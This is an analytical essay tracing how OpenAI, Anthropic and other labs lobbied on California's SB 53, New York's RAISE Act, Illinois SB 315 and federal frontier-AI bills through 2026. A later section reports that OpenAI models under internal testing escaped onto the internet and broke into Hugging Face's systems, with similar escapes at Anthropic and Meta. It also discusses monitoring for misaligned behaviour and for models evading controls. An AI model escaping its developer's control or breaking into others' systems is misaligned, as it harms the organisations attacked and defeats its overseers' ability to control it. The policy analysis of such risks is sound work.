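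The change of government gave companies an opportunity to seek relief from state laws, and OpenAI took it as state bills were multiplying. Microsoft and Anthropic also commented to the White House but did not mention preemption, so politics did not determine every lab's position.

### Why Anthropic opposed the ban

Anthropic would have benefited from the moratorium much as its rivals would have. It sold Claude in every state, and its investors Google and Amazon were reportedly lobbying for the moratorium.

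Anthropic's market position could still explain some of its opposition. It already published its safety policies and test results, so a transparency standard would require little change from it and would oblige less open rivals to catch up. It also had smaller spending commitments than OpenAI and therefore less to lose from a delay. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), Amodei suggested that some AI companies were taking on too much risk by committing hundreds of billions of dollars. These facts explain why Anthropic would like a transparency law, but they explain less well why it publicly attacked a measure that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported, when governors and attorneys general were already fighting it.

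Anthropic's view of risk better explains its opposition to the moratorium, because the company had stated that view before Congress took up the measure. In August 2024 it told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and that Congress might not act in time. Anyone who believed both would consider a ten-year ban on state action dangerous. Amodei's op-ed opposing the ban took little effort, and Anthropic remained a member of TechNet, which had proposed its own narrower moratorium.

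Altman and Amodei both expected powerful AI soon, but they drew different conclusions about regulation. Altman, who expected AGI before the end of Trump's term, concluded that lawmakers would struggle to write rules that stayed useful. Amodei concluded that someone had to remain able to write them.

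## State safety laws from SB 53 to Illinois, 2025 to 2026

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed safety laws for frontier AI developers. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies like itself as already compliant with the state's rules, but by June 2026 it was recommending that Congress base a national law on all three states' measures.

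### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold SB 1047 also used, and puts most duties on those with annual revenue above $500m. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the nearly final bill, these large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

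When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection. Large developers face fines of up to $1m per violation.

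SB 53 sets no required level of safety for models. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, or require outside audits or a means of shutting models down. Earlier drafts of SB 53 required audits from 2030, set a maximum fine of $10m and protected contractors who reported dangers. Lawmakers removed all three provisions in response to the bill's opponents, and the last amendments are dated 5 September 2025.

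In one respect SB 53 is stricter than the final version of SB 1047, whose main fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53 the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. But the fines, capped at $1m per violation, are tiny for these companies. At its revenue run rate at the end of 2025, OpenAI took in $1m in less than half an hour.

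### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments, and was the first large AI company to do so, according to KQED (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

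Anthropic argued mainly that, without a law, competition could give labs with increasingly powerful models growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 only partly reduces those incentives, because a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Much of SB 53 matched what Anthropic had requested for SB 1047, including safety plans that companies write themselves, penalties for breaking those plans and 15 days to report incidents. Anthropic therefore didn't need new evidence about AI to support the bill.

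Anthropic accepted two departures from its 2024 position. SB 53 creates no liability for catastrophes, although such liability had been central to Anthropic's 2024 proposal. The bill also protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public, even when their employer has broken no rule. Anthropic had asked lawmakers to remove a similar protection from SB 1047, but now listed it among SB 53's achievements.

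Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already made such disclosures, so the endorsement committed the company to little new work. But it put Anthropic at odds with its trade association, TechNet, which opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. TechNet and two other business groups argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek. Newsom's expert group had given the same warning. Anthropic wanted the law to require more detail about tests and let regulators update the rules, but it did not ask lawmakers to restore the audits they had just removed.

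### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025, four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter about state AI rules, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat frontier developers as complying with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. The EU code is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. The letter did not name SB 53 or any other bill.

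OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the European code, which would meet the first condition. It arguably already met the second, because it had agreed to work with CAISI on testing its models for capabilities that matter to national security. Lehane's wording would have required a developer only to sign, not to show California that it was keeping its promises. An agreement to test for national security risks might not have required the developer to publish anything or protect whistleblowers.

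Lehane's argument against duplicate requirements was reasonable. He wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and reporting the same facts twice in different formats does not improve safety. He was also right that federal agencies can use classified information to run tests that states cannot. But SB 53 required companies to disclose their own tests rather than having California test models, and a state does not need classified information to require disclosure.

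Lehane's letter to Newsom resembled the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed to the White House in March. The Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws six weeks before the letter, but California could still exempt companies from its own law.

OpenAI got a much smaller concession. The final law lets the emergency services office accept federal rules in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal rules are at least as strict. In *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom called this a "compliance pathway". A developer has to follow the federal rules to use it, and signing an agreement is not enough.

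Later accounts disagree about whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. Industry Insider, a news site covering state government technology, put OpenAI and Meta among the bill's most vocal opponents, and Goryachev (2026) wrote that OpenAI had opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said the company had only sent "comments for harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The official analysis lists OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent, which supports Kwon on whether the company formally opposed the bill.

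OpenAI's critics have the better case on the substance. Nathan Calvin, whose group Encode sponsored the bill, said the letter sought to "gut" it. That fairly describes its likely effect on OpenAI and any other lab with a qualifying agreement, although the duties would have remained for everyone else. Calvin also objected to Lehane's later statement that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). He had a personal grievance as well, because that August OpenAI had subpoenaed him for his private communications about the bill. Kwon attributed the subpoena to the company's lawsuit with Musk.

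After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Tech Policy Press, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*). SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported OpenAI's caveat, "if implemented correctly". OpenAI had earlier sought an exemption from California's rules without formally opposing SB 53. Its later claims to have helped pass the bill do not mention that request.

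### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that was tougher than SB 53, with fines of up to $10m for a first violation and $30m for later ones. Hochul opened negotiations by proposing a text almost identical to California's, and lawmakers agreed to adopt it with a few stricter provisions, according to City & State (2025). The rewrite cut the maximum fines to $1m and $3m, kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

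IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support when Hochul signed the act. She had secured the milder version by then, so their support is weak evidence of what they thought of the original. Calvin said OpenAI had weakened the act, largely by pressing Hochul to follow California. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026), Lehane gave a compatible account, saying that OpenAI had had particular success in shaping both states' laws through their governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

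### Two bills in Illinois

OpenAI backed a bill limiting developers' liability before it supported SB 315. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported in April that the company supported SB 3444, which covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1bn of property damage. A developer with a published safety plan would not have been liable for such a disaster unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly. For example, if a lab carelessly skipped a test and its model then helped someone make a chemical weapon, the victims might have been unable to recover damages from the lab.

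OpenAI said this approach reduced the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, called it "pretty indefensible", because companies would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company backed SB 3261, which required public plans for safety and child protection and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

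Both labs would have benefited from the shield, so financial interest does not explain why Anthropic opposed it. Its position fits its 2024 argument that liability should encourage developers to take care. Anthropic may have given up little by opposing the bill, though, because experts told Munis it was unlikely to pass.

In May OpenAI endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It uses the same template as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It was also the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law and keeps its own safety commitments, so a developer with a weak safety framework could pass.

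Anthropic supported SB 315 too, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers had clarified auditors' qualifications, what audits cover and how company secrets are protected after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others. The Illinois dates and fines below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

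| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1m | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |

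### Reverse federalism

In the Politico interview, published in May 2026, Lehane explained the strategy behind OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315. Congress was deadlocked, so OpenAI would persuade several large states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". He compared this to the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass one. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules that would give the public confidence in AI.

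Lehane said that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was what kind of rules they would write. His reasoning resembles that of the business groups in Broockman's study of Medicare, which backed a smaller scheme because they expected to lose. Expecting regulation gave OpenAI a reason to support the laws even if it would have preferred none, though this does not prove that Lehane disliked them.

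Lehane had called for harmonisation since the August 2025 letter, but at first he wanted California to accept commitments that companies had made elsewhere. By 2026 he wanted states to impose similar duties directly. These duties gave OpenAI more obligations under state law, although still not many. Calvin, who had expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits, said he was pleasantly surprised. He called the company's earlier lobbying "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset.

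### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI described the federal law it wanted to build on these state laws in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June. The law would require developers to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure their models' weights against theft. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year, and CAISI would have a larger role.

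Congress would make CAISI a permanent body with its own funding, access to classified computers and authority to certify outside assessors. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

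Together these conditions could make the evaluation largely ineffective. OpenAI did not say when CAISI had to be ready or who would decide that it was. A government that understaffed the centre could postpone the requirement indefinitely, or let models through because their evaluations ran late. The deadline has a legitimate purpose, since without one an understaffed agency could hold back a safe model for months, but it also suits a company with large fixed computing costs.

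On liability, OpenAI wrote that the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Less than seven weeks earlier, Munis had reported OpenAI's support for SB 3444, which would have protected negligent developers from liability in the worst disasters. OpenAI could say that the bill was not a blanket safe harbor, because it did not protect intentional or reckless conduct. Even so, the new wording suggests a move away from the bill's approach, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

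The blueprint was weaker than California's SB 53 in one area. It asked companies to report incidents involving "deployed models", while SB 53 also covers incidents during a company's internal use of a model. But the blueprint would require the most capable developers to undergo regular technical assessments by CAISI-certified organisations, and highly capable internal models would be among the first assessed. None of the three state laws gives a government body such a role in checking the models themselves.

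The blueprint would also have Congress preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal framework was in place. States would keep their authority over matters such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education. This was a better offer than OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, which asked for preemption in exchange for a voluntary partnership, because binding federal duties, many of them modelled on state laws, would now replace the preempted laws.

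### Why OpenAI changed its approach

Deadlock in Congress best explains why OpenAI shifted its efforts from Congress to the states. It turned to Newsom soon after the moratorium failed, and developed its state strategy after Congress again failed to pass preemption that autumn. Lehane gave the deadlock as his reason, and outsiders can check it against the votes. But the deadlock does not explain the audits, because each new requirement makes the state laws less alike. A company that wanted only matching laws would have asked Illinois to copy California, as Calvin had expected.

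In the blueprint, OpenAI also reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning that AI was speeding up the development of AI, and said this might become the most important safety issue of the coming decade. It gave no measurements, but the concern plausibly explains its new federal proposals for CAISI to measure this progress and for assessors to examine models inside companies. It is a poor explanation for the state strategy, because Lehane had been praising matching state laws since at least February, and yearly checks on whether a company follows its own framework are only loosely related to self-improvement.

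Matching laws are also cheaper to follow. A lab can use much the same framework and model reports in all three states, which lawmakers estimate make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Where the laws differ, it can adopt the strictest rule, such as the 72-hour deadline. This saving helps explain why OpenAI wanted New York to follow California, but not why it accepted audits, which cost money and let outsiders examine its internal controls, although the company can easily afford them.

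Public opinion may better explain OpenAI's support for audits. Lehane told Politico that a government role would make people more confident in AI, and an outside auditor is more reassuring than a company's own report. That would be a commercial motive for supporting stricter rules, since distrust can lose a company customers as well as votes in a legislature. OpenAI may also have concluded that audits work, but it cited no experience that led it to think so.

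After Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane made audits part of the core standard he wanted other states to copy, along with safety frameworks and incident reports (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He warned that further additions risked "policy creep" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

He still wanted a single national standard, as he had in 2024, and still thought the federal government should handle national security risks. He told Politico that the states would in effect create the standards OpenAI had "originally called for at the federal level". If Congress followed the blueprint, it would replace the Illinois audit requirement with a federal one, perhaps before the first audits in 2028.

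## OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules, August to December 2026

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next four months, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules and began promoting "speed limits" for AI. At the time, its losses exceeded its revenue, Anthropic was outselling it, and it was preparing to sell shares. OpenAI still asked for at least as much regulation as it had in June, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always weaken a lab's support for regulation.

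### The July incident and the August request

OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 covers some incidents inside a company, but California said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, said that settling for SB 53 had been a mistake.

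OpenAI changed its own practices before it asked for new laws. TechSpot reported that for two weeks the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. It also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, and resumed some of it under tighter controls. OpenAI pays for its chips whether or not it trains on them, so these pauses are better evidence of concern than a policy statement. But the company also had a commercial reason for caution, because a second break-in could have driven customers away.

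On 21 August OpenAI wrote that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. No other major lab had asked for changes to the law. A year earlier, Lehane had asked Newsom to treat companies like OpenAI as already compliant with the state's rules.

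OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This closely matches what had just happened to Hugging Face, which makes that break-in the obvious cause of the request. The definition is also narrow enough to exclude a model that escaped and copied itself to a rented server without accessing anyone's confidential information, although Altman had told senators in 2023 that a licensing agency should test for self-copying. The request came about ten days before the California legislature's deadline for passing bills, so OpenAI was unlikely to face the new duties soon.

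### The September requests

On 9 September Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. He cited OpenAI's June blueprint as the path to a federal law, so OpenAI may still have wanted the blueprint's proposals that he did not mention.

| Subject | June blueprint | 9 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour, when a model violates human intent or set limits | Developers assess the risk, and outside assessors review their monitoring | Developers must monitor for it and show that their safeguards work | Stricter |
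| Incidents | Developers report those involving deployed models | Developers must also notify organisations whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing | New |
| Pace of development | CAISI gives policymakers information about it | Governments set shared standards for when development should slow or stop | Stricter |
| Testing before release | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models but cannot block them | Common testing requirements, with no agency named | Less specific |
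| Independent assessment | Yearly audits and regular technical assessments | Independent assessment | Less specific |
| State laws on frontier safety | Congress preempts them | States should "raise the bar" until Congress acts | Preemption left out |
| Whistleblowers and liability | Protection for staff, no blanket safe harbours for companies | No mention | Left out |

The June blueprint's reporting rule would not have covered the July break-in, because OpenAI had not deployed the models. The September rule would have covered it. That rule was also broader than the August request, because it included cases where a model altered or destroyed another organisation's systems, but it required notice only to the victims. Lehane supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, and wrote that OpenAI was still working out which ones to include.

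Stanciuc listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane's post describes the gate as a check OpenAI had introduced for itself, which its new model Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. Lehane did not ask Congress to impose it on anyone. He wanted governments to decide when development should slow or stop, and wrote that if OpenAI could not meet certain safety standards without slowing progress in capabilities, the standards should come first. In June, OpenAI had proposed only that CAISI inform such decisions. Neither proposal would give an agency the power to enforce them.

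Lehane's silence on preemption is hard to interpret. He wrote that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which is friendlier to states than his warning about "policy creep" after Illinois passed its law. But he still described state laws as a baseline for Congress to adopt, and the blueprint he cited would then stop states from regulating the same risks.

A week later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety and consumer groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). OpenAI's requests came fairly close to this. Lehane wrote that democratically accountable standards should replace the labs' own rules, although he also planned to write industry standards with other labs in the meantime. The groups also insisted that states keep the power to go further than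 Congress, which OpenAI had opposed in June and did not accept in September.

OpenAI was also more willing than others to accept a weak bill. The day after Lehane's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Lehane's post explains OpenAI's willingness, since he wrote that Congress should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good and that the greater risk was waiting too long.

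### Four California bills

Lehane endorsed four California bills in the same post and attributed some of the endorsements to the "recent jump in capabilities". OpenAI may previously have opposed those bills, stayed neutral or ignored them.

The change is clearest on SB 813, which sets up a process to designate independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. After Illinois passed its law, Lehane said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September he still preferred a federal system, but wrote that California could help establish the rules while Congress failed to act. This reason is political, although a jump in capabilities could have made OpenAI less willing to wait.

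AB 1405, which creates registration and independence rules for AI auditors, required less of a change, since OpenAI had asked in June for common auditing standards that would work across jurisdictions. AB 1864 requires makers of synthetic genes and of desktop gene synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. Lehane gave no earlier position on the bill. More capable models make such screening more urgent, but OpenAI had good reason to support it long before Astra, since it had warned about biological threats in February 2025.

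SB 1119 requires age checks, independent audits and parental controls for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. OpenAI had signalled its support before the September post. Lehane presented the bill as building on protections in ChatGPT and an earlier child safety proposal that OpenAI had backed. OpenAI's support for the bill has little to do with a jump in capabilities.

The endorsements may also have come too late to affect some of the bills. Lehane described all four as heading to Newsom, but Stanciuc reported that the governor had signed two of them the day before.

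### The negotiations over Adam's Law

On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, which is probably SB 1119, since their contents closely match. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires chatbot companies to provide crisis support, age verification and parental controls, limit advertising targeted at children, and have a way to report incidents. Companies are also liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, including self-harm content and emotional manipulation that isolates users from friends and family.

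Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, negotiated with the three legislators who wrote the bill, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). A source familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but would not say which points caused them. OpenAI told Forlini that its role had been to educate legislators about its models, for instance by explaining that ChatGPT has no endless scroll like a social media feed and that most teenagers use it for specific projects.

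An OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved". Anthropic negotiated an exemption on the grounds that it does not allow users under 18. That is a reasonable basis for exempting it from rules on children's accounts, but it means Anthropic's participation is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted the costs.

OpenAI accepted more liability under Adam's Law than under the liability shield it had backed in Illinois in April. The two bills deal with different harms, so OpenAI could consistently support both. Still, its acceptance suggests that public pressure can lead a lab to accept stricter rules. Openly opposing a law named after someone whose death journalists and legislators had linked to OpenAI's product would have seriously harmed the company. O'Leary announced OpenAI's support after the legislature passed the bill, and said it would set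 the standard for the safety of young people using AI.

### Speed limits, November 2026

On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI would launch a policy and publicity campaign as soon as voting ended. The company planned to propose new mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. Lehane called these "speed limits" and said they would keep people in control. The campaign also included agreements with communities near data centres, help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and a push for global standards. OpenAI wanted to rename its data centres "AI compute campuses".

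Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the limits more fully on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Such a limit would restrict how capable AI is at any given time rather than how fast it improves, so a developer could comply with it and still break a speed limit, or the reverse.

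OpenAI's leaders had already suggested a limit on speed, a yearly cap on capability growth, in their May 2023 post on superintelligence. The main change was that OpenAI now wanted safeguards to be mandatory. The 2023 post makes it harder to dismiss the November campaign as a slogan invented for the election. It also makes it less likely that a recent discovery about AI prompted the campaign, because OpenAI's leaders had seen the case for such limits more than three years earlier.

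### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft

Anthropic had asked for more than OpenAI in June, when Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough" and that the government should be able to block dangerous models. It appeared to retreat in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans and a Democrat had introduced in July.

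The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, but evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's or the evaluators' views. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of releasing the model.

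The draft would have preempted state safety laws such as SB 53 and barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. However, Hashim credited Anthropic with better provisions than FRONTIER's on security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

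Hashim thought the draft read like a victory for Anthropic's business interests, but he also attributed it to fear of an executive branch that had targeted the company. That fear explains the court procedure well, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had given it reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. It does not explain why Anthropic wanted to stop state courts from suspending models or to let evaluators certify themselves. Those provisions would mainly have made compliance easier. A month earlier, Anthropic had been among the critics who feared that the Senate talks would let the industry police itself.

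Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other criticisms. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed new principles for AI legislation. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

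Google, Meta and Microsoft left less public evidence of their positions that autumn. Google and Meta took part in the negotiations over Adam's Law, and Axios reported that Meta was also strengthening its ties with Democrats before the election. One of Meta's models had escaped too, but Meta did not join OpenAI in asking California to extend SB 53 to models in training. An escape alone is therefore not enough to make a lab ask for regulation. OpenAI may have responded differently because its models had broken into a well-known company, which made the incident more alarming and more damaging to its reputation.

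### Three bills in Congress

Congress's proposals became stricter over the same months. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, Roll Call reported. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and its sponsors wanted to avoid rules that varied by state. Hashim reported that the bill would have preempted state laws on frontier AI much as Anthropic's draft would have.

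By early December Trahan had revised FRONTIER, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Who can block a release | State laws on frontier safety |
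|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI | No public body | Congress preempts them |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Outside evaluators, who can certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Congress preempts them |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | The government | Stronger laws remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model | Stronger laws remain |
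| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government staff inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Stronger laws remain |

Hashim and colleagues did not report how any lab responded to the three bills, but the labs' own proposals show where they would have to compromise. OpenAI could not support any of the three without abandoning its June position on blocking releases. MONITOR comes closest to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, and it would require the kind of prior approval that he called disastrous in 2025. Anthropic accepts blocking releases in principle, but its October draft would have required the government to go to court first.

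The SAFE AI Act would be the best test of OpenAI's November campaign. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. A lab that sincerely wants such a speed limit should find this provision easier to accept than the bill's liability rules, which would hold developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against other people. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so a lab could also support it and still face little constraint in 2027.

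### Which causes fit which steps

OpenAI already wanted binding federal rules, including mandatory audits and evaluations, when it published its blueprint on 2 June. That was the day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, and the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Reports of a U-turn in September therefore date the main reversal at least three months too late. The July incident and the new model, Astra, can explain only what OpenAI added after June.

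The incident clearly explains the August request and the September rule on notifying victims, since both describe what had happened to Hugging Face. It also explains much of the request for mandatory monitoring, but not the endorsements of bills on gene synthesis or children's chatbots.

New capabilities better explain the September requests on the pace of development. OpenAI was already working with Astra in August, so its staff could have seen what the model could do before the public did. Lehane cited Astra, evidence that AI was speeding up research, and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution". But he also wrote that AI systems were not yet improving themselves without human help, and OpenAI had already reported early signs of self-improvement in June. OpenAI seems to have come to see the problem as more urgent. The break-in was also evidence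 of what the models could do, so the capability explanation cannot be fully separated from the incident.

Public opinion had been moving in the same direction. Hashim wrote that AI safety became a much bigger political issue over the summer, after the incidents and the warnings from labs' employees. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had a commercial interest in public trust, arguing that technical leadership would matter little if people did not trust AI enough to adopt it. As an explanation, that interest fits OpenAI's conduct on Adam's Law and the data centre promises in its November campaign better than new capabilities do. A poll that Transformer published in early December found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down, but it came too late to influence OpenAI's decisions that autumn.

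The midterms best explain the timing of the November campaign. Lehane's team had been saving proposals since August and planned to release them between the election and the start of the new Congress. Because the company made these plans before anyone voted, it was responding to an expected Democratic victory rather than an actual one. The same expectation may help explain why Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, since a company that foresaw a stricter Congress in January would have preferred a compromise with the old one. The deadline is also consistent with a belief that dangerous systems were close and a law was needed quickly.

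Lehane attributed OpenAI's policy priorities and their urgency to rapidly advancing capabilities. That may explain the content of the speed limits, even if the election determined their launch date. It is a less convincing explanation of the whole campaign, because more capable models are not a reason to rename data centres.

Investigations are harder to link to particular steps OpenAI took. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and Axios expected Democrats to prioritize scrutiny of technology executives close to Trump. A lab facing such threats has reason to appear cooperative, but it could do that without asking for a duty as specific as notifying the victims of a break-in. California's conditions on OpenAI's restructuring dated from October 2025, so they cannot explain a change that began in August 2026.

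Stanciuc observed that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Several of OpenAI's requests matched what it was already doing. It had introduced monitoring of all Astra's activity, including its written reasoning, and was developing its own framework for reporting incidents. Rules like these would require little change from OpenAI and might force rivals to catch up. The advantage would have been modest, because Lehane wanted to exempt small developers and the remaining rivals were mostly rich enough to comply. It also explains OpenAI's choice of rules better than its timing, since a large lab would have had much the same advantage in 2025.

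By the end of the year, a national law would also have required labs to give up less than it would have in the spring. Hashim and colleagues described MONITOR's licensing system as in effect formalising the Trump administration's current approach, and the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Labs that already faced federal checks could gain from a law that made those checks more predictable. Anthropic's wish for a court procedure is consistent with this motive, which OpenAI may have shared.

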